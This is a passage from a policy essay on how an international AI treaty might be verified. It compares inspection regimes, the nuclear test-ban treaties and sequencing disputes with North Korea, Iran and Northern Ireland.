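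The MIRI draft removes that risk but has a serious drawback. The two countries' Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, and its decisions to act require consensus. As the article on voting is worded, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the OPCW's council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. The draft partly compensates by having American and Chinese inspectors at monitored training runs and, as MIRI's *Summary* explains, by committing both countries to do their own verification through their intelligence services.

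The veto also affects the threshold. The director-general can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit, so A could loosen the agreement by refusing to update the threshold. A rule that the threshold falls every year unless both governments vote to keep it would reverse this advantage.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest another way to avoid a veto. Unusual readings from a monitoring network would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They argue that states have avoided formal challenges when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. But A and B would have to agree on the trigger in advance and accept some false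 alarms. If the network watched 400 data centres and each had a 2% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would make about eight unnecessary visits a month.

The proposal is based on 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In multilateral treaties, inspectors from an institution did the work 47.4% of the time. The proposal cites this as strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty an institutional inspectorate, modeled on the OPCW, but the precedent is weaker than that because such inspectors appear in slightly under half of the multilateral cases. An agreement that began with only the United States and China would more closely resemble the bilateral treaties, in which a joint commission and national inspectors were usually enough.

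The same data suggest a reason to build an institution anyway. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one party to another. An organisation can invest in cameras, seals and data links that it will use for decades. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and would send inspectors when something looks wrong.

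A network of institutes would be the easiest to start because most of its members already exist. It could agree on common tests and harnesses before a treaty depended on the scores, which would prevent some disputes over them. But it has no right to enter a laboratory in another country, and China was not a founding member of the existing network, which governments launched in November 2024. The UN's scientific panel on AI has wider membership but only assesses evidence. Neither body could tell B whether A was hiding a training run.

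### Recruiting inspectors

An AI agency would compete for staff with the companies it inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. They point out that earlier inspectorates recruited people with fewer alternatives in the private sector.

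Governments could afford to close the pay gap. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $8 million to $13 million a year at the lower rates and $50 million to $300 million at the engineers' rates. The larger sum is a lot for an international organisation but little for the governments of the two largest economies. It may be harder to persuade other member states to approve salaries several times higher than those of their own senior officials.

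Some inspection work doesn't require frontier researchers. Technicians can count chips and maintain cameras, and lawyers can check declarations. Under the MIRI draft, however, inspectors would also have to confirm that training code uses only approved techniques. A developer hiding an unapproved technique would have its best engineers write that code, so the agency would need at least a few people of similar ability to read it.

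The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which spreads jobs among nationalities but forces out experienced people. An agency with 100 inspectors would have to replace at least fourteen a year under such a limit. For an AI agency, the limit would also create a security problem, because an inspector who had spent years reviewing A's training methods might join a company in B. A long ban on former inspectors working for developers would reduce this risk but make recruitment harder. Governments could instead lend staff from their national institutes for a few years, but those staff would remain loyal to their home employers.

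The shortage of specialists is one of the better arguments for starting early. *The Scramble* counted so few that an oversight body could not hire several hundred experienced inspectors in the month after a treaty is signed, whatever salary it offered.

### A body with no limit to enforce

Critics could object that an organisation founded before its mandate is clear will drift towards whatever its members will fund. The IAEA's early years partly support this, since governments were keener to receive nuclear technology than inspectors. An AI equivalent might turn into a provider of training courses and cheap computing. The OPCW's preparatory commission avoided drift because its founders had given it a specific list of tasks. A and B could likewise give the agency specific tasks without agreeing on a limit, such as publishing the error rates of three verification methods within a year.

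Capture is harder to prevent, because the parties with the most to hide also have the most expertise. The UN commission of 1946 had a mild form of this problem. Its scientific committee found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible, but most of its information came from the United States, so the Soviet representative called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". An AI agency that relied on developers' data, and on engineers who hoped to return to those developers, would invite the same objection. Joint measurements at test sites would help, since neither side would have to trust the other's figures. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China also control the budget and appoint the director-general, so other members might regard the body as captured from the start.

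The agency could also become a substitute for limits. While the UN commission met, the Soviet Union built its first bomb and the United States enlarged its arsenal. Each could present its participation as evidence of good faith. Preparatory bodies can also last much longer than their founders intended. The one for the nuclear test ban treaty has existed since 1996. Today, a government could fund an AI inspectorate, point to it when voters worry, and let its companies continue as before.

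An expiry date for the agency would put some pressure on governments to agree on a limit, but the inspectors might also be disbanded just as the talks were about to succeed. It would probably be better to give the agency work that is useful even without a limit, such as receiving declarations of large training runs and checking a sample of them. The founders could also require it to publish how many large runs it could not examine, so that voters and legislators would be less likely to mistake the agency's existence for control over AI.

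## Nuclear test bans: the same three parts in different orders

Governments have been negotiating limits on nuclear tests since 1958 and have tried several of the orders described so far. In 1963 they wrote a rule to fit the monitoring they already had. In 1974 they set a numerical limit first, then took sixteen years to agree on how to check it. Scientists rehearsed the monitoring for two decades before the 1996 treaty, and an international body has since built most of the network, although the treaty is still not in force. Much the same governments were limiting the same activity each time, so the order probably explains some of the differences in results.

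A test ban restrains weapons indirectly, much as a compute threshold restrains capability. A country could probably build a simple bomb without testing it, but its generals would have little confidence in an untested design that was compact or very powerful.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all tests. A test in the atmosphere releases radioactive particles that another country can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground test may release none, and seismologists of the time could not always tell its tremor from a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit where suspicious tremors began, but the Soviet Union saw the visits as a chance to spy.

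By early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Khrushchev thought he had met the American terms because, he said, an American negotiator had told a Soviet colleague that a few inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had meant eight to ten.

The number of inspections meant little by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose seismologists can narrow a year's tremors down to ten suspicious ones, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors always recognise a test site when they visit it. Three inspections would then have a 30% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 70% chance. If the Soviet Union held one secret test a year for five years, three inspections a year would have an 83% chance of catching at least one, and seven would have a 99.8% chance. If the list had a hundred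 tremors instead of ten, those five-year chances would fall to 14% and 30%. Seismology good enough to cut the list from a hundred to ten would therefore have helped far more than four extra inspections a year. A government might have accepted three inspections a year if it feared a whole series of tests, but could reasonably have refused seven if it feared a single one.

Daley stresses that neither figure came from a technical expert. He also notes that the two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five might not have produced a ban.

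In August 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no inspectors and no institution. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, usually called "national technical means".

The treaty took effect within about two months and greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But testing moved underground, where about three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place, most of them after 1963. Both superpowers went on developing new warheads. The negotiators reached agreement quickly because they settled for banning what they could already monitor, but the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

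### A limit of 150 kilotons

Eleven years later, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The limit was due to start in March 1976.

This time both sides had to measure the size of an explosion as well as detect it. Seismologists did so from the magnitude of the tremor:

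magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The number b is about 0.8, so a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.8 to the magnitude. The number a depends on the rock. The American site in Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the vibration. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies above older and colder rock that carries it well, so an explosion there registers more strongly abroad than an equal one in Nevada.

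The value of a is about 4.0 in Nevada and 4.4 in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.14, but an American analyst using the Nevada value would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts had calibrated their methods largely in Nevada, and they lowered their estimates of Soviet yields more than once as they learned about the rock in Kazakhstan.

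Even with the right value of a, individual readings varied. In the 1980s, the usual American estimate was that 95% of seismic readings were accurate to within a factor of two. A test of exactly 150 kilotons could therefore register as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. If the United States wanted no more than a 2.5% risk of wrongly accusing the Soviet Union over such a test, it had to wait for a reading above 300. The table compares this with a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3, assuming that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

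| Accuracy of a reading | Lowest reading that justifies an accusation | Chance of accusing over a 200-kiloton test | Chance of accusing over a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 50% |
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 58% | 99.9% |

Random errors partly cancel out over many tests. The average of sixteen readings, each accurate to within a factor of two, is accurate to within a factor of about 1.2. But a wrong value of *a* shifts every reading in the same direction, so averaging more tests doesn't correct the error. Only an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site could correct it, and the Soviet Union would have to disclose the yield.

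The negotiators had foreseen this, and the treaty's protocol called for each side to hand over geological data and the yields of some of its tests. But this exchange would happen only when the two governments exchanged ratifications. The United States held back from ratifying because it doubted the verification, so it never received the data that could have reduced its doubt. A summary by the arms control historian Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as being "in Senate limbo" during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

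Both governments had nevertheless announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, though later analysis mostly supported the view that Soviet tests had stayed around the limit.

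The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 resolved the impasse. In August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the yield from the speed at which the cable shortened. The United States claimed that this method was accurate to within about 30%, but it required foreign technicians at a weapons test site. Each side also recorded the tremors, so it could compare its seismic estimate with a direct measurement.

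A new protocol in June 1990 allowed each side to measure on site any test that the other expected to exceed 50 kilotons, and to record it at three seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to none, and it took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had already held its last test on 24 October, according to Comănescu (2026) in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, so the verification system, which had taken sixteen years to agree on, never applied to a Soviet explosion.

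Setting the threshold first still helped, because it ended the largest tests in 1976. But it also led to more than a decade of accusations that neither side could prove or disprove, which gave opponents of further arms control a useful argument.

### Two decades of rehearsal

A separate effort began in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of seismologists from many countries, including both superpowers. There was no treaty for the group to support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 but did not finish the talks, and the Geneva conference gave no mandate to negotiate one until 1993.

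The group studied how countries could pool their seismic data, and then tried it out:

- In 1984 participants exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times and strengths of tremors, over the telecommunications network that weather services used.
- In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, which let experts in other countries repeat the analysis.
- From 1995 a core set of stations sent data continuously to an experimental centre near Washington, and others supplied recordings on request.

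The monitoring system in the 1996 treaty closely follows the last design, with primary stations, auxiliary stations and one international data centre. Negotiators still had to add sensors for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. But they started in January 1994 with a seismic system that many of their governments had already helped to run, and the treaty was nearly complete by August 1996.

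Political conditions had also changed. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely in a bargain that included a test ban. Kendall, Saveleva and Yue, in a collection of research papers from the test-ban treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026), add that the United States also wanted to stop smaller nuclear powers from reaching American levels of sophistication. By the paper's count, the United States had held 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45. A ban would preserve the lead of the countries that had learned most from testing, just as a freeze on AI training would preserve the lead of the most advanced developers.

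The Geneva conference could make decisions only by consensus. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the talks stopped on 9 August without one, mainly because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority on 10 September.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. This avoids the problem that had held up the 1974 treaty, which was estimating yields near a limit. But the smallest explosions are the hardest to detect or to distinguish from other tremors, so the treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site if at least thirty of the fifty-one members of the treaty organisation's executive council agree.

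### A network without a treaty in force

The treaty will take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. All of them took part in the Geneva talks and had nuclear reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that bound every country able to build a bomb, but the rule lets any one of the 44 stop the treaty from taking effect.

The signatories created a preparatory commission in November 1996 to have the verification system ready for entry into force. The commission is based in Vienna, uses the name of the future organisation, the CTBTO, and has been preparing for thirty years. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90% of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready. The network was designed to detect an explosion of 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and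 it now detects one of 500 tonnes. It recorded all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably below a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete.

Ratification has gone well everywhere except where it is needed. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th party this summer, but nine of the 44 are missing:

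| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified in 2000 and revoked in 2023 | Russia |

Some of the nine are also waiting for one another. According to the paper by Kendall, Saveleva and Yue, China sees the lack of American ratification as the main obstacle, and its former chief negotiator said in 2014 that China would probably follow if the United States ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because senators doubted that it could be verified. Russian lawmakers justified revoking their country's ratification in 2023 as restoring "parity of obligations" with Washington. But weeks later, in December, Russia completed the last of its 32 stations and laboratories in the monitoring network, and Floyd says it still sends their data to Vienna. A government can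 apparently find it much easier to support monitoring than to accept the obligation being monitored.

Nobody can request an inspection under the treaty because it is not in force. In 2026, the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. An inspection soon after the alleged explosion might have helped resolve the dispute.

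The allegation also revived an old argument about "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity in salt weakened the signal about seventyfold. With that much muffling, a five-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 70 tonnes, well below the network's worldwide detection level. But the cavity would have to be almost 90 metres across, and the tester would have to hide the digging and keep the radioactive gases in. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, reported that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the Nevada experiment with the kind of testing that China has allegedly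 carried out.

The voluntary halt to testing has also become less secure. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), President Trump said on 30 October 2025 that he intended to resume American testing to keep level with Russia and China. He had given the order to the Department of War, which, as Lewis and Stein point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), does not test nuclear weapons, so nobody could be sure whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Putin told his officials to consider whether Russia should prepare tests of its own. In November 2026 a Russian envoy repeated that Moscow would respond in proportion if another country tested first. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)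 reports that they announced no arms control talks.

Meanwhile the preparatory commission practised the inspections it is not yet allowed to carry out. About 250 experts spent six weeks in Namibia that autumn investigating an imaginary nuclear test with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Russian experts took part. Similar exercises took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

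### Did better instruments bring agreement?

| Treaty | Order in which governments settled the parts | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Existing monitoring determined the rule, with no institution | A treaty in force within about two months, and a move to underground tests |
| 1974 | Threshold first, verification sixteen years later, no international body | A limit that both sides largely observed, and years of accusations |
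| 1996 | Monitoring methods first, then a total ban, then a working institution | A strong network, very few tests, and no right to inspect |

Daley takes his view that adequacy is a political decision from Nancy Gallagher's history of the subject. Her history is a reason not to conclude from the last row that governments agree once scientists have solved verification. Some politicians also exploit genuine uncertainty, as they did with decoupling. Decoupling was physically real, but neither side could derive its standard for verification from the physics. Opponents of a complete ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheat, while supporters emphasized the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of getting caught.

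The dates mostly support her view. Seismology hardly improved between the deadlock of early 1963 and the treaty of that August. The governments dropped the part they could not agree on, a few months after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them into wanting some agreement. The cable method was not new in 1988 either, but Gorbachev's government would now allow foreigners onto its test site. Two years earlier, it had let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Group of Scientific Experts held its first worldwide trial nine years before the Geneva conference had permission to negotiate a ban.

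Technology explains even less of what has happened since 1996. The network became twice as sensitive as its designers had planned, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. In 2001 Russia suggested extra checks at former test sites, hoping to persuade the United States to ratify, but the United States did not take up the offer. In 2023 the United States proposed that the nuclear powers observe activities at one another's sites, but neither Russia nor China responded. Both sets of checks were technically feasible.

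*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) finds something similar across 31 arms control agreements. It scores the strength of each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, and agreements on the most dangerous weapons average only about 14 points more than the rest. The highest scores go to agreements such as the 1991 START I treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The study attributes the exceptions to politics more than to the danger of the weapons. But Wan, Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves and did not measure political conditions separately, so this explanation is more an informed interpretation than a tested finding.

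The scientists' work still mattered a great deal. The political opening for a complete ban lasted only a few years in the mid-1990s. If seismologists had begun in 1994, they would probably have been holding their first trials when the Senate rejected the treaty. Because the two superpowers had no shared measurements under the 1974 treaty, they argued for over a decade about a number that one joint experiment could do much to correct. Political change seems to have decided when agreement was possible, but the scientists' preparation let governments agree on more before the chance passed. The doubts about small tests also shouldn't be dismissed as pretexts. Floyd himself says that the network will never detect explosions close to zero yield, which is why the treaty needs its inspections.

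### What carries over to AI

The Joint Verification Experiment would be fairly easy to copy. A and B could each do a training run of an agreed size while the other measured it with its own power meters and network taps. Each would learn how inaccurate its instruments were under the other's conditions. The 1974 protocol suggests that they should exchange such data before ratification, while the data can still influence it.

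The Group of Scientific Experts is also a useful precedent because governments let their experts cooperate for years without first agreeing on what the results would be used for. Baker, who later led *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The paper recommends building a limited system for AI early, with powers that governments can extend quickly. The CTBTO's history supports only the advice to start early. Its monitoring network has grown steadily although the treaty is not in force, but it cannot carry out inspections until nine more governments ratify it.

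The experience of 1963 is more of a warning. If A and B limited only what they could already monitor, such as training in very large data centres, developers would have a reason to move to smaller sites or to methods that need less training. Such an agreement might still be worth having, just as the 1963 treaty was worth having because it reduced people's exposure to fallout, but it would probably not slow the competition much.

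AI negotiations cannot follow the test ban's timetable. A kiloton was the same in 1996 as in 1976, so the experts could spend twenty years on instruments and still measure the right thing. A compute threshold becomes outdated during negotiations, so even the test ban's two and a half years of formal talks would be long for AI.

AI also has no equivalent of the seismic signal. An underground nuclear explosion sends tremors across borders that other countries can record without permission, so Norway can detect a test in North Korea. Suspicious events are also few enough to manage, since the world has had fewer than twelve nuclear tests in three decades. Outsiders can see that a data centre is operating, but they need the owner's cooperation to find out what it is doing. Even routine monitoring of AI would therefore require the kind of access that the test ban treaty reserves for rare inspections.

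A single completed training run might also be worth far more to a violator than a single nuclear test. One small secret test might improve a warhead, but it would hardly change the balance between countries with thousands of them, which is partly why governments could accept some uncertainty about tests below 500 tonnes. The United States could also maintain its existing warheads without testing, through a large programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments. AI developers have no comparable substitute for training. A and B would probably insist on a stricter adequacy standard than the nuclear powers did, and they would have much less time to meet it.

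## Disputes over who performs first

In the test ban talks, governments argued mainly about what to ban and how to verify compliance. The parties to four other settlements, over North Korea, Iran, Northern Ireland and eastern Ukraine, had largely agreed on paper what each would do but disagreed about who would act first.

### A reactor "at an appropriate time"

Starting in 2003, North Korea discussed its nuclear weapons programme with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea refused in the first round to dismantle the programme unless the United States first normalised relations and signed a non-aggression pact. The United States rejected the pact.

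Two years later the six governments agreed on an exchange in a joint statement, published in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China* (2005). North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea, and the other five governments offered energy assistance. The six agreed to proceed in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". North Korea also wanted a light-water reactor, a kind of nuclear power station less suited to making bomb material than the reactor it already had. The others agreed to discuss one "at an appropriate time".

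The two sides contradicted each other about that phrase within a day. Hill (2005), head of the American delegation, said in *North Korea -- U.S. Statement* that the time would come only after North Korea had eliminated its weapons and programmes, proved it to everyone's satisfaction and returned to full compliance with IAEA safeguards. North Korea's Foreign Ministry said in KCNA's *Spokesman for DPRK Foreign Ministry on Six-Party Talks* (2005) that the United States would first supply the reactor, and North Korea would then rejoin the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Until then, the ministry said, the Americans "should not even dream" of dismantlement. Dawn's *N. Korea's demand for reactor raises stakes* quotes the North Korean envoy, Kim Gye-gwan, as saying "there is nothing we should give up first."

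Both governments departed from the statement, which promised a discussion of the reactor. Hill postponed that discussion until after disarmament, while North Korea treated the promise as one of delivery. "Action for action" could not settle the dispute, because the statement did not match particular actions with each other or say who would start. In *Light Water Reactors at the Six Party Talks*, Hayes, von Hippel and colleagues rejected the common view that North Korea was acting in bad faith, and suggested a Russian-designed reactor as a solution. The Americans might have accepted a different supplier more easily, but the six governments would still have had to decide when it would build the reactor.

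### Fuel oil and soil samples

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, after the US Treasury had caused banks to freeze its accounts. When talks resumed, negotiators chose smaller exchanges. In 2007 North Korea shut down its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and received 50,000 tons of fuel oil. That October it promised to disable them, so that restarting them would take longer, and to hand over a "complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) sets the aid in return at the equivalent of a million tons of fuel oil, including what had already arrived. The United States would move towards removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism "in parallel" with North Korea's actions.

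These steps were easy to divide, so each side could respond to delays without walking out. The U.S.-Korea Institute's *SAIS U.S.-Korea Yearbook 2008* (2010) describes how North Korea matched the pace of disablement to the pace of the aid. *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* (Crail, 2008) reports that in November 2008, for example, North Korea complained of late deliveries and began removing fifteen fuel rods a day from the reactor instead of thirty. At that rate, removing the remaining rods, about 3,000, would take 200 days instead of 100. By January 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*, North Korea had completed eight of the eleven disablement steps and received about 60% of the fuel aid.

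In June 2008 North Korea declared about 37 kilograms of plutonium, while an American estimate allowed for up to 50. The gap of 13 kilograms is more than one and a half times what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Inspectors could have narrowed it by analysing samples from the sites. President Bush told Congress that he would remove North Korea from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, which he could do after 45 days. When that period ended on 11 August, he held back because the two sides had no written verification protocol. North Korea stopped disabling Yongbyon three days later, as Crail (2008) recounts in *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*.

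In October the negotiators compromised. The United States had first asked for access to any site on request but settled for access to undeclared sites by mutual consent, the Arms Control Association reports. A State Department summary reproduced by the Acronym Institute listed sampling among the agreed measures. Bush removed North Korea from the list, and disablement resumed. In November, however, North Korea said it had accepted only site visits, document reviews and interviews. American officials replied that it had agreed verbally to sampling.

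At the December meeting, the United States, Japan and South Korea wanted the promise in writing, and North Korea refused. The chairman's statement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2008) confirmed that disablement and energy aid would continue in parallel, but on verification the six parties could only "evaluate" their progress. The following April, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It said it would never return to the talks and no longer considered itself bound by them (*Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy*).

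In *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling*, Sigal (2018) blames the United States for changing the order. His best evidence is a speech in which Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, said that her government had moved issues such as verification from phase three into phase two. Cha (2008), who had worked on North Korea in Bush's White House, calls this reading nonsense in *Déjà vu All Over Again*. He maintains that all six governments understood verification to be part of the declaration phase, and that North Korea broke its word. Hill took the same position that September, saying that a declaration without a protocol was "only half the obligation" (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*, 2008).

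The October 2007 text supports Sigal on the narrow point, since it contains no verification protocol, and the clearest American statements that Cha cites came eight months later. But the United States could hardly have accepted a declaration as "correct" without checking it, and the text left open who would judge correctness and when. Other observers thought that North Korea was simply demanding more in return. Gary Samore, a former American official, expected it to allow sampling "if the price is right". Cha also suspected that Kim Jong-il's illness was a factor. None of this settles whether North Korea would ever have given up its weapons, since it could have refused to return to the talks either because the bargain had been broken or because it had never meant to complete it.

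### Iran and the waiting signature

Iran's dispute with the United States and five other powers concerned uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran wanted relief from sanctions before it gave up its capacity to enrich. The other governments feared that Iran would accept the relief and keep its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

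The interim deal of November 2013 covered six months and was renewable. Iran stopped enriching above 5% and began diluting or converting its stock of 20% uranium. In return it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in eight instalments. Two of these depended on progress with the dilution, which the IAEA checked. The largest instalment was $550 million, about 13% of the total, so neither side had to risk much on any one exchange.

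The full agreement was harder to divide. In April 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, demanded that sanctions end on the day of the agreement, while the Obama administration insisted on seeing Iran's nuclear steps first. The negotiators reconciled the two by separating legal acts from their effects, using a series of named days:

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015 | The negotiators endorsed the text |
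| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | The United States and the EU issued legal orders for sanctions relief, to take effect later, and Iran began its nuclear steps |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | The IAEA reported that Iran had finished the listed steps, and the relief took effect |

Iran therefore performed first, though it could already see the signed orders. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The IAEA's report triggered the relief, so the parties did not have to negotiate again over whether Iran had done enough. Further restrictions were to end on two later dates, in 2023 and 2025.

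The arrangement worked until President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not restrict missiles. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits in stages, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against an agreed ceiling of 3.67%.

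President Biden wanted to return to the 2015 nuclear agreement, and Iran said it did too. Both knew what compliance required because they had complied before, but each asked the other to go first. Khamenei added that Iran would resume compliance only after verifying that sanctions had been lifted. This request was reasonable but slow to satisfy. Inspectors can count centrifuges in days, but Iran would have to spend months trying to use foreign banks to learn whether they would really handle its money.

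Iran's foreign minister suggested that the EU coordinate the steps, and diplomats in Vienna listed what each side would do. The talks broke down in 2022 over two other Iranian demands: a guarantee that a later American president would not leave the agreement again, and an end to the IAEA's inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. American officials called the demand about the inquiry irrelevant to the agreement, while Iranian officials blamed the breakdown on the lack of guarantees. The dispute over guarantees was also partly about who would perform first, since Iran would have disposed of its uranium at once in return for benefits that depended on the next American election.

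In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran restricted inspections. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began the thirty-day procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which they had the right to use only until October. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed on a framework for inspections with the IAEA on 9 September, but wanted the threat of sanctions removed before it went further. The sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called this legally void, arguing that the Americans had broken the agreement first and the Europeans had failed to make up for it. The Europeans disagreed about the order of the breaches and pointed to six years of Iranian violations.

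### Weapons before talks

In Northern Ireland, republicans wanted the territory to join the rest of Ireland and unionists wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the main republican armed group, declared a ceasefire in August 1994, and unionist armed groups followed in October. The British government then demanded that the IRA begin to give up its weapons before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join all-party talks. Republicans replied that nobody had set this condition before the ceasefire and that the IRA could disarm only after a settlement.

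The British and Irish governments asked a panel of three outsiders, led by former US senator George Mitchell, to study the problem. The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996) concluded that the armed groups would not disarm before talks, whether or not they should. It found both sides' concerns reasonable. Unionists feared that armed parties would use the threat of violence to influence the talks, and republicans feared that the demand to disarm first was a tactic to keep them out.

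The panel proposed that the parties consider some disarmament during the talks, "rather than before or after". To reassure unionists in the meantime, every participant would commit to six principles, including total disarmament and a renunciation of force. An independent commission would verify the disarmament. The armed groups could hand over their weapons, reveal where they were or destroy them under the commission's supervision. The panel also asked for laws against forensically testing the weapons or using them as evidence in court, so the groups could disarm without incriminating their members. Restricting what the authorities could do with the information was a practical answer to the worry that inspections reveal too much.

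Sir Patrick Mayhew, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told Parliament that the government accepted all the recommendations (Hansard, 1996). But the government also wanted an election before the talks, which republicans saw as a new precondition. The IRA ended its ceasefire on 9 February 1996 with a bomb in London that killed two people. Talks began that June without Sinn Féin, which joined only in September 1997, after a new British government dropped the demand for prior disarmament and the IRA restored its ceasefire. The parallel plan brought the parties into talks, and Sinn Féin accepted the six principles, but the IRA gave up no weapons while the talks lasted.

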